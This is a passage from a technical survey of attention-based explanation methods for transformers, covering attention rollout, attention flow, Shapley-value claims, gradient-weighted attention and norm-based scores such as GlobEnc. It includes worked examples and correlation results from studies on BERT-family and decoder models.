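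The two results are compatible. The texts averaged about 53 tokens, so a 10.7% share is still more than five times an equal one, which may be enough to tell the token apart from the others. But a last-layer attention weight on the position of "film" is mostly a weight on other words, even if "film" can still be recovered from that position.

*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) showed that this mixing weakens the agreement between attention and attribution. The study used 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens and applied the same contribution measure to the output of every head in BERT, first for the vectors entering the head's own layer and then for the original input tokens. The contributions of the layer's input vectors matched the attention weights closely, with a Pearson correlation above 0.85 for 90% of the heads. For the original tokens, the correlation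 was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median head was below 0.25 in the last four layers. Spearman's rho fell similarly, with a median below 0.7 by layer 3 and below 0.25 in the last layer.

The correlation within a layer is high partly because a head multiplies every incoming vector by the same value matrix. Apart from effects through the softmax, the gradient for each vector is therefore its attention weight times that matrix. The fall in correlation with depth is more informative, because both comparisons use the same attention weights, texts and gradient method, so the difference must come from the layers below the head.

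Pascual and colleagues also found that BERT's lower layers attend mostly to earlier words and its upper layers mostly to later ones. The contributions of the input tokens were much more evenly balanced. The later positions already contain information from earlier words, so attending to them does not mean that the upper layers draw mainly on what follows a word.

Separator tokens raise a similar problem. Some heads put most of their weight on them, which looks like an attention sink. Pascual and colleagues found that the vectors at these positions contain general information from across the text, so a head that attends to a separator may be using a kind of summary. However, Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT's middle layers, the heavy attention to separators disappears after removing the part of the attention pattern that has no effect on the head's output. We therefore can't determine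 from a large weight alone whether the head is using information from the separator or whether the weight has no effect on its output.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It has four steps:

1. Average the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix $W$ per layer.
2. Allow for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the attention step and adds it to the result. Rollout represents this path by the identity matrix $I$ and gives it half the weight, so that each row still sums to one: $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$.
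3. Multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers, $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.
4. Read off the row of $R$ for the position that the prediction depends on.

Multiplying the layers' attention matrices together gives a score for each input token relative to a given position in a higher layer. The score is the sum over all paths from that position down to the token, where each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it.

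Suppose a two-layer model reads the classification token (CLS) followed by "good film". The rows below give the attention weights before and after the second step. Only the CLS row matters in the second layer because the classifier uses only that position.

| Row | Weights on CLS, good, film ($W$) | With the residual term ($A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 |
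| Layer 1, good | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Layer 1, film | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 |

In the second layer, CLS gives "good" a weight of 0.10 and "film" a weight of 0.70, so last-layer attention makes "film" look seven times as important. But in the first layer, the position of "film" took most of its attention from "good". Rollout takes this into account:

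- good: 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.28
- film: 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.30

The remaining 0.42 goes to CLS. The word "film" now scores slightly higher than "good". If we leave out the residual term and multiply the $W$ matrices directly, "good" gets 0.72 and "film" gets 0.20.

The residual connection's share of one half is therefore an important assumption. Abnar and Zuidema get it by writing a layer's output as $(W + I)$ times its input and rescaling the rows. This treats the attention output and the vector it is added to as equally large, which need not be true. If attention's share is $\lambda$ in both layers instead of one half, "good" scores $0.4\lambda + 0.32\lambda^2$ and "film" scores $\lambda - 0.8\lambda^2$. The two are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.54, so a small increase from 0.5 reverses the ranking.

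### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, it computes the largest amount that could flow between that token and the position used for the prediction without exceeding the capacity of any pipe. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, each word has three paths to CLS, and they share no pipes, so their capacities can simply be added:

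- good: min(0.60, 0.15) + min(0.05, 1) + min(0.35, 0.40) = 0.55
- film: min(0.60, 0.15) + min(0.05, 0) + min(0.35, 0.60) = 0.50

In deeper models, different paths can share a connection, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm. Attention flow runs this calculation separately for each token, so the scores don't sum to one.

| Method | good | film | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie |
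| Last-layer attention | 0.10 | 0.70 | film |
| Rollout | 0.28 | 0.30 | film |
| Rollout without the residual term | 0.72 | 0.20 | good |
| Flow | 0.55 | 0.50 | good |
| Flow without the residual term | 1.00 | 0.40 | good |

Flow assigns each word the full 0.35 that CLS receives from the position of "film", because either word alone could have supplied it, while rollout splits the 0.35 between them. Flow is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much each token could have contributed, and it tends to give several tokens similarly high scores. Rollout usually gives sharper differences between tokens, but Abnar and Zuidema point out that these are not necessarily more accurate, given how many simplifying assumptions are involved.

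Flow also takes much longer to compute. By their estimate, doubling the length of the text multiplies the computing time by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

### Does tracing attention raise agreement?

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where people know which word matters. The model reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, it should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They trained a transformer with six layers of eight heads each, and it was right 96% of the time.

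They compared the attention scores for CLS with two attribution scores on 2,000 test sentences. One was the input gradient. The other, called blank-out, is leave-one-out for the probability of the correct answer, with an "unknown word" token in place of the removed one. The mean Spearman correlations, with attention traced from three different layers, were:

| | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradient, layer 1 | Gradient, layer 3 | Gradient, layer 6 |
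|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow correlate with blank-out scores at about 0.7, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Raw attention in the first layer already reaches 0.69, so rollout and flow barely improve on it. For correlation with gradients, rollout is level with first-layer raw attention (0.54 against 0.53), and only flow is clearly better, at 0.61.

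First-layer attention is a reasonable baseline because its weights refer directly to input tokens. It can't fully explain a prediction, because it leaves out the other five layers. It may do well here because the task is simple enough for CLS to attend to the relevant noun in the first layer.

The first-layer results also show how much one special token can affect the correlation. In that layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual term, which raises the score CLS gives itself to at least 0.5 and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The drop in correlation from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come from CLS moving to the top of the ranking. As with attention sinks, one token can easily have this effect in a short text.

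The guaranteed score for CLS shrinks with each layer and can be as low as 0.02 after six. Part of the rise in rollout's correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore come from CLS dropping in the ranking again, rather than from better tracing of the words. Recomputing the correlations without CLS would show whether it does.

Abnar and Zuidema also tried the methods on DistilBERT, fine-tuned for sentiment on SST-2. The correlations with gradients were between 0.08 and 0.14 for all three methods in every layer they reported. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They used only 100 texts, and the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.02. Any gain from tracing attention across layers is small and could be partly noise. This result is consistent with You et al., who found that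 rollout was nearly unrelated to leave-one-out on BERT.

### Why rollout can lose information with depth

The poor results on pretrained models may arise because rollout accumulates attention sinks. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout matrices for six pretrained models, including BERT and Llama 3.2. In all of them, rollout was concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences. An explanation that hardly changes with the sentence reveals little about why a model made a particular prediction.

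Multiplying many matrices also tends to make the rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyse this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how different the rows of a matrix are. For a matrix $P$ with rows $p_i$ that each sum to one, it is

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \|p_i - p_k\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences. The coefficient is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no token in common. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. If every layer has a coefficient of 0.8, for example, the coefficient after 12 layers is at most 0.07. (If the layers' coefficients are close to 1, the bound guarantees very little.)

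When the coefficient is small, rollout gives nearly the same scores from every starting position. The scores can still favour some tokens heavily, but the ranking for CLS is almost the same as the ranking for any other position. It shows where attention collects in the network as a whole and gives little information about which tokens CLS in particular drew on.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, with one token per variable. The rows of the rollout matrix became more alike with depth. They ranked the variables by the total rollout each received from all positions and compared this ranking with one from an approximation to SHAP. The full rankings agreed only weakly, although some variables ranked highly in both. They used rollout to study how attention spreads through the model and explicitly did not treat it as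 a faithful attribution.

### Early tokens in decoder-only models

In decoder-only models, which generate text, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this restriction, called causal masking, would bias both rollout and flow towards the start of the text. Their own experiments used a model without it.

A three-token text shows how the bias builds up. Suppose each position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. The first token gives all its weight to itself, the second gives 0.5 to each of the first two, and the third gives 0.33 to all three. The content of the tokens plays no role, yet rollout from the last position favours the first token more with every layer:

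| Layers | Scores without the residual term | Scores with the residual term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09 |
| 12 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 |

This happens because the first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the same holds for learned attention in a causal model with only attention layers and certain limits on the size of the learned matrices. The scores converge on the first token exponentially as layers are added. The proof relies on the fact that softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero.

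The bias toward early positions is partly a real property of such models. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to look up an item in a list, with the right item equally likely to be in any position. The networks still did better when the right item came early, and the advantage grew with depth. Correcting rollout to treat every position equally could therefore hide this effect.

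But large language models don't depend on the first token alone, as rollout would suggest. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how strongly the next-token prediction responds to the token at each position, averaged over many texts. The influence was typically highest at the start and the end and lower in the middle. They suspected that rollout fails to show this because it fixes the residual connection's share at one half. They instead measured attention's share in layer $t$ as

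$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X_t\| + \|U_t\| - \|X_{t-1}\|}{2\|X_t\|}$$

where $X_{t-1}$ holds the vectors before the attention step, $U_t$ is what attention adds and $X_t$ is their sum. If $X_{t-1}$ has size 10 and attention adds something of size 2 in an unrelated direction, the sum has size 10.2 and attention's share is about 0.11. In the "good film" example, a share of 0.11 in both layers would give "good" a score of 0.05 and "film" a score of 0.10, so "film" would be clearly ahead.

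They compared three versions of rollout with the measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset, using models with up to 176 billion parameters. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that influence would have to move along the text to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The mean distance was 0.62 without the residual term, 0.60 with the fixed share of one half that rollout usually uses, and 0.09 with the measured shares.

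This is strong evidence against the fixed share in large decoder-only models, but it concerns positions, not words. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged influence over whole collections of texts, and for some models they removed all effects of content from the attention weights. A method can predict that early tokens matter more on average and still fail to identify the important word in a particular sentence.

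Flow also favors earlier tokens, but less strongly than rollout does. If every pipe between visible positions has the same capacity $c$, the first of three tokens can send $3c$ to the last position, the second $2c$ and the third $c$, because earlier tokens have more positions to pass through. These ratios are the same for any model with two or more layers, whereas rollout's bias keeps growing with depth. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) corrects for position by dividing each token's flow by a factor that would make all the scores equal if all the weights were equal.

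### Are attention flows Shapley values?

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued that flow has a theoretical advantage over raw attention and rollout. If flow scores were Shapley values, like the scores in SHAP, they would satisfy several fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never adds to the payoff.

What a Shapley value explains depends on the players and payoff of the game. In SHAP, the players are input tokens and the payoff is the model's output. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game, the players are the tokens in one layer, and the payoff is the total flow through the attention network when only some of those tokens can pass it on. The scores therefore divide the attention flow among the tokens, not the prediction. A token could have a large flow score and no effect on the output, for instance because its value vector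 is close to zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for this payoff, which does not reflect whether a prediction is correct.

Their proof also has a gap because it assumes that blocking one token doesn't change how much the others in its layer can send. Metzger and colleagues give a counterexample in which two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, but that position can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone could use all of that capacity, so how much one adds depends on whether the other is blocked. The Shapley value of each token is 0.25, but a maximum-flow algorithm might assign 0.5 to one and nothing to the other.

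Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, conclude more broadly from the same kind of case that the scores in this game are not well defined. Several flows can reach the maximum, so the scores are not unique, as Shapley values must be. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the attention network in two equivalent ways, and the two versions gave different scores for every sentence they tried. This problem doesn't affect flow as Abnar and Zuidema defined it, because they compute a separate maximum for each token, and the size of a maximum is unique even when several routes reach it.

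Both later papers repair the claim. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows, which they admit makes the result trivial. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term to the optimisation so that it selects a single flow, but they also define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. When payoffs are defined this way, any list of numbers, including raw attention weights or random scores, is a list of Shapley values. The Shapley property is therefore not a good reason to trust flow more than other attention-based explanations.

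### Adding gradients to rollout and flow

Rollout and flow use only attention weights and a residual term. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that attention-based methods such as rollout show how a model routes information internally, but do not measure a token's influence on the prediction. Many newer variants use gradients to try to capture that influence.

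GAE multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient before applying rollout. The gradient makes the scores specific to one output, unlike those of plain rollout. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) analyses the method as a simplified model that keeps only attention and residual connections. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) instead uses absolute gradients to remove the classifier's influence and focus on the attention mechanism. This makes sense for studying attention, but it discards the distinction between evidence for and against a class.

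Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested three versions of flow, with capacities based on attention weights, on the positive part of their gradients, or on the positive part of the two multiplied together. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability (higher is better):

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
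|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Flow, attention only | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Flow, gradients only | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Flow, attention times gradients | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, while attention-only flow did better on four. Tracing attention through the layers therefore does not guarantee a better explanation, and the result depends on whether rollout or flow is used.

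Combining attention with gradients gave the best results of all the methods tested on every dataset except Yelp. However, on SST-2, IMDB and Amazon, gradients alone account for most of the improvement over attention-only flow. On IMDB, attention-only flow scored 0.31, gradients alone 0.49 and the combination 0.50. The success of the combined method is therefore only weak evidence that attention weights themselves identify the important tokens.

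## Adding value vectors, residual connections and normalisation

An attention weight is only one factor in how much a token adds to a layer's output. The head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, and the layer then adds the residual connection and normalises the result. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) includes most of these factors in rollout scores for BERT. On film reviews, the scores' average correlation with a gradient-based score rose from −0.24 to 0.77. A model with a single attention layer helps explain why, because we can write out its attribution scores exactly.

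### One attention layer, worked out

Suppose a model has one head, and its output is a linear function of what that head produces. Each token's value vector then matters only through a single number, $v_j$, which is what the output would be if token $j$ received all the attention. The output is the weighted average of these numbers:

$$y = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

If the value map is linear too, then $v_j = u \cdot x_j$, where $x_j$ is the token's embedding and the vector $u$ is the same for every token.

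If we hold the attention weights fixed, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $x_j$ is $a_j u$. Gradient times input is therefore $a_j v_j$, which is the token's contribution to the sum. Saliency, the length of the same gradient, is $a_j \|u\|$, so it ranks the tokens as attention does, even when gradient times input ranks them differently.

In practice, changing a token also changes its score $s_j$, the scaled query-key product that enters the softmax. A small rise in $s_j$ increases $a_j$ at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ at the rate $a_j a_k$. The net effect on the output is $a_j(v_j - y)$, so the full gradient is

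$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = a_j u + a_j (v_j - y)\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_j}$$

The second term is zero when $v_j$ equals $y$, because giving more attention to a token whose value equals the average does not change the average.

Leave-one-out has a similar form. Deleting token $j$ rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one again, and the original output minus the new one is

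$$y - y_{-j} = \frac{a_j (v_j - y)}{1 - a_j}$$

Every term in these scores contains $a_j$, which is why attention usually correlates positively with attribution. (The classification token is an exception, because its embedding also supplies the query.) The other factors are what attention omits, and they can easily change the ranking. Suppose a sentiment model reads "pretty awful film" and gives the words these weights and values:

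| | film | awful | pretty | Kendall's tau with attention (absolute scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $a_j$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Value $v_j$ | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | – |
| Saliency, weights fixed (up to a constant) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, weights fixed | 0 | −0.60 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Effect of a small rise in $s_j$ | 0.385 | −0.490 | 0.105 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.28 | −0.61 | 0.12 | 1 |

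The output is −0.55, which classifies the review as negative. "Film" receives most of the attention but contributes nothing to the sum, so gradient times input ranks it last. Leave-one-out ranks it first because removing it raises the attention on "awful" from a fifth to two thirds and lowers the output to −1.83. "Film" affects the output only by reducing the effect of "awful", and whether that counts as importance depends on how importance is defined.

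Dilution is less of a problem in long texts. If a token has a small weight and its value is large compared with the output, its leave-one-out score is close to $a_j v_j$.

We can also use the formula $a_j v_j$ to estimate roughly how much agreement to expect. Suppose the logarithms of $a_j$ and $|v_j|$ are independent and normally distributed. If both have the same spread, tau between attention and the absolute contributions is 0.50. It is 0.70 if $\log |v_j|$ has half the spread of $\log a_j$, and 0.30 if it has twice the spread. A tau of 0.5 can therefore arise even when attention weights affect the prediction exactly as the formula describes, because the values are unrelated to the weights.

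### Why attention agrees better without context

The same formula explains most of the high agreement that Jain and Wallace found for their context-free encoder, which is very nearly the one-layer model above. Each of the encoder's hidden states is a linear projection of one word's embedding followed by a ReLU, and the output depends on the attention-weighted sum of these states.

Their gradient score is also gradient times input. They took the derivative with respect to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the word present and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. By the chain rule, this derivative is the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding. Since they held attention fixed, each word's score is $|a_j v_j|$ times the same constant for every word (ignoring any constant term in the projection). They were therefore comparing $a_j$ with a score that has $a_j$ as a factor.

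Jain and Wallace defend holding attention fixed as the natural choice. It measures how the output would respond to a small change in a word if that word's attention weight stayed at the value shown in the heatmap. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but it favours agreement between attention weights and attribution scores.

That choice only partly explains the high agreement. Leave-one-out lets the weights readjust, and its tau with attention was also about 0.375 higher on average for the context-free encoder than for the BiLSTM. In the BiLSTM, a word also influences the hidden states at other positions, so its gradient is a sum that includes effects scaled by those positions' attention weights. The word's own weight is only one of many in that sum, which weakens the link between attention and attribution.

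### Several heads, and LIME

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) formally analysed a one-layer classifier with several heads in this way. Their gradient has the same two terms as the one above, averaged over the heads. Because each head has its own vector $u$, the length of the averaged gradient is no longer proportional to the average attention weight. With more than one head, saliency and averaged attention can therefore disagree even when attention is fixed.

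They also derived an approximate formula for LIME, in a version that replaces deleted words with an "unknown word" token. If $\tilde a_j$ and $\tilde v_j$ are the weight and value that this token would have at the position of word $j$, the LIME score for $K$ heads is roughly

$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\left(a_j^{(h)} v_j^{(h)} - \tilde a_j^{(h)} \tilde v_j^{(h)}\right)$$

LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with that of its replacement. A word with a large weight scores close to zero if the unknown-word token would have contributed the same amount, so the score depends partly on the choice of replacement. The approximation assumes a long text in which no word receives much of the attention, so it does not apply to the three-word example. For a review of 99 tokens, the formula closely matched the output of the standard LIME software.

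Lopardo and colleagues give an example in which the signs and the values both matter. Their model classified the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Average and maximum attention over heads were both highest on "popular", but none of the five other scores ranked that word first. Every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative.

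The analysis does not cover residual connections or models with several layers. Lopardo and colleagues did test one classifier with six layers of six heads, comparing LIME scores with average first-layer attention for a single negative review. Pearson's r was −0.42 with signed LIME scores and 0.67 with absolute ones. This fits the formula, since the important words counted against a positive label and attention weights are never negative, but one review is very weak evidence.

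### Norm-based scores

In a full transformer, a head's output does not go straight to the prediction, so there is no single number $v_j$ that describes what a token adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using the length of the vector that the token adds to the head's output. If $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, the score is

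$$\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

The score for a whole layer is the length of the sum of the vectors from all its heads. Unlike an average of attention weights, this score falls when vectors from different heads cancel each other out.

Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of $f(x_j)$ typically varied by about 22% around its mean, which would be a fairly small correction if it were random. But it was far from random for the tokens that attract the most attention. The Spearman correlations between attention weight and vector length were:

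| Token | Correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

When a head puts a large weight on a separator token, that token's value vector tends to be short, so the token contributes little to the head's output. This supports the usual explanation of attention sinks.

BERT also appears to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found that this rank had a correlation of 0.75 with average vector length, but only 0.06 with average attention weight. An explanation based on attention weights alone would therefore overrate words like "the" and "of", even with the special tokens removed.

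A norm-based score has no sign and does not depend on the vector's direction. A long vector that points in a direction irrelevant to the classifier counts as much as an equally long one that decides the prediction. The norm is a cruder factor than $v_j$, the factor missing from attention in the one-layer model, because $v_j$ measures only the part of the value vector that affects the output.

### Residual connections and normalisation

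The vector that the residual connection carries past the heads can be much longer than anything attention adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, therefore extended the norm-based score to the whole attention block. The vector that position $i$ receives from position $j$ becomes

$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_h a_{ij}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_j) + [i=j]\,x_i$$

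where the last term applies only if $i$ and $j$ are the same position. They then measured how much each position mixes in from the others, after normalisation, with the ratio

$$r_i = \frac{\left\|\sum_{j \neq i} z_{i \leftarrow j}\right\|}{\left\|\sum_{j \neq i} z_{i \leftarrow j}\right\| + \|z_{i \leftarrow i}\|}$$

Rollout in effect assumes a ratio of about one half. The measured ratios were considerably lower, so attention moves less information between tokens than researchers had thought. Over 12 layers, the share of a token that stays at its own position throughout is $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, if the ratio is 0.5 in every layer, and 28% if it is 0.1.

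Layer normalisation comes after the residual connection in BERT. It subtracts the mean $m(z)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(z)$, multiplies each entry by its own learned weight and adds a learned constant:

$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Once we know $s(z)$ for the position's complete vector, we can split everything else, except the constant $\beta$, exactly into one part per token.

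Dividing by $s(z)$ scales all the parts equally, but the weights $\gamma$ can change which part is longest. Suppose two tokens contribute the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 4), ignoring the subtraction of the mean. The second vector is longer, 4.1 against 3.2. Weights of $\gamma = (10, 1)$ change the vectors to (30, 1) and (10, 4), making the first nearly three times as long as the second. If a later step multiplies the first entry by 0.1, the original order returns.

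The second half of each BERT layer consists of a feed-forward network, another residual connection and another normalisation. Modarressi and colleagues added this second normalisation to the score. They left out the feed-forward network's direct contribution because the network is nonlinear and cannot be split among the tokens in the same way. They then multiplied the layers' matrices together, as in rollout, and called the result GlobEnc. Unlike rollout, GlobEnc does not add a fixed residual term, since the scores already include the actual residual connections.

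### Which additions raise agreement

Modarressi and colleagues tested each part of the score separately on BERT models trained for three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They used rollout throughout and took the scores for the classification token in the last layer. The reference was a variant of gradient times input. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the same entry of the embedding and takes the length of the resulting vector, so it has no sign. The mean Spearman correlations were:

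| What rollout combines | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no residual | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed residual (ordinary rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual shares | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, fixed residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
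| Norms, actual residual, first normalisation only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms, actual residual, both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Value vectors and residual connections both make a large difference, and on SST-2 their effects are nearly additive. Switching from weights to norms raises the correlation by 0.55 without a residual term and by 0.54 with a realistic one. Using realistic residual shares raises it by 0.30 for weights and 0.29 for norms. The two effects are not fully separated, because Modarressi and colleagues took the measured shares for the attention weights from the full GlobEnc scores, which already depend on the value vectors.

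Some of the improvement from norms may come from just a few tokens. SST-2 sentences are short, and norms reduce the scores of the special tokens and punctuation marks on which rollout tends to concentrate. The correlation among ordinary words might therefore rise by less than 0.55. Recomputing the table without special tokens would show whether it does.

The most surprising result is that adding only the first normalisation eliminates the agreement, even though it makes the score more complete. Modarressi and colleagues also checked individual layers on 256 SST-2 examples, using gradients between one layer's vectors and the next as the reference. The score with only the first normalisation did clearly worse there too, so rollout is not the cause. They found that each normalisation has a few extreme weights, and that an entry with an extreme weight in one tends to have an opposite extreme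 in the other. They suspect that the two partly cancel, as in the example with factors of 10 and 0.1. A score that stops between them measures the vectors while a few entries dominate their length. Including more parts of the model therefore does not steadily improve an explanation.

The pattern was similar in BERT-large and in ELECTRA, which has a different training objective. On SST-2, GlobEnc had a correlation of 0.83 with BERT-large and 0.64 with ELECTRA, while ordinary rollout had correlations of −0.25 and −0.37. In both models, including only the first normalisation again brought the correlation close to zero or below it on all three tasks.

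Combining layers also turned out to be essential. These are the SST-2 correlations for the classification token's scores in a single layer and after rollout up to that layer:

| Score | Layer 6 alone | Layer 12 alone | Rollout to layer 6 | Rollout to layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Norms and residual | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GlobEnc score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

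The residual connection has little effect in a single layer because it changes only the classification token's score for itself. It matters much more across layers, where it determines how much of each word's information is still at its original position when a later layer attends there. Tracing information by multiplying the layers' matrices therefore helps when the matrices measure what each position contributes, but it produced a negative correlation when they used attention weights and a fixed residual.

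Rollout adds little after the first half of the network. Modarressi and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early and makes only minor adjustments later. That may be true, but rollout would also add little if the later layers' matrices were close to the identity, with each position mostly keeping the information it already had.

Modarressi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 for ordinary rollout, while Abnar and Zuidema found small positive correlations, at most 0.14, on the same dataset. The first study used BERT and a reference that multiplied the gradient by the embedding. The second used DistilBERT, which has half as many layers, and a reference based on the gradient alone. Either difference could affect the sign, and nobody has varied them one at a time. On both models, the correlation for ordinary rollout is far below GlobEnc's 0.77.

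GlobEnc uses no gradients, but it is only a partly independent check on gradient-based scores. A norm-based score multiplies the attention weight by a transformed input vector with the weights held fixed, as gradient times input does in a one-layer model. Tokens with large embeddings may therefore score highly on both. GlobEnc also gives the same scores whichever class the researcher wants to explain. In experiments by You and colleagues, integrated gradients had almost no correlation with leave-one-out on BERT, so GlobEnc's high agreement with one gradient score may not extend to the effects of removing words.

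Value vectors also improved agreement in the comparison by Maiorca and colleagues on a model that generates text, though less dramatically.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Norms measure how much a token adds to a layer, but they carry no information about whether the prediction depends on it. Gradients can supply this. Grad-SAM, a method by Barkan and colleagues, multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient and averages over all layers and heads. As Eggen and colleagues write it, for class $k$,

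$$M_k = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell h)} \odot \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial A^{(\ell h)}}\right)$$

GAE, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, also multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Eggen and colleagues justify this product as a first-order approximation. If the output were linear in the attention weights, the product would equal each weight's contribution. The approximation assumes each weight can change independently, but softmax forces the weights to sum to one. It therefore leaves out the dilution that made "film" important under leave-one-out.

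In the one-layer model, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $a_j$ is $v_j$. Attention times gradient is therefore $a_j v_j$, which equals gradient times input with the weights held fixed. Taking only the positive part makes the score specific to a class. For "pretty awful film", only "pretty" has a nonzero score for the positive class (0.05), and only "awful" has one for the negative class (0.60).

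In this model, gradient-weighted attention and gradient times input agree perfectly by construction wherever the contribution is positive. In deeper models the two scores differ, but they are still computed from some of the same quantities. Suppose attention weights were unrelated to a set of gradient scores and had the same spread on a logarithmic scale. By the same calculation as before, the product of the two would still have a tau of 0.5 with the gradient scores. An increase from near zero to 0.5 after multiplying by gradients is therefore no evidence that attention has become a better explanation.

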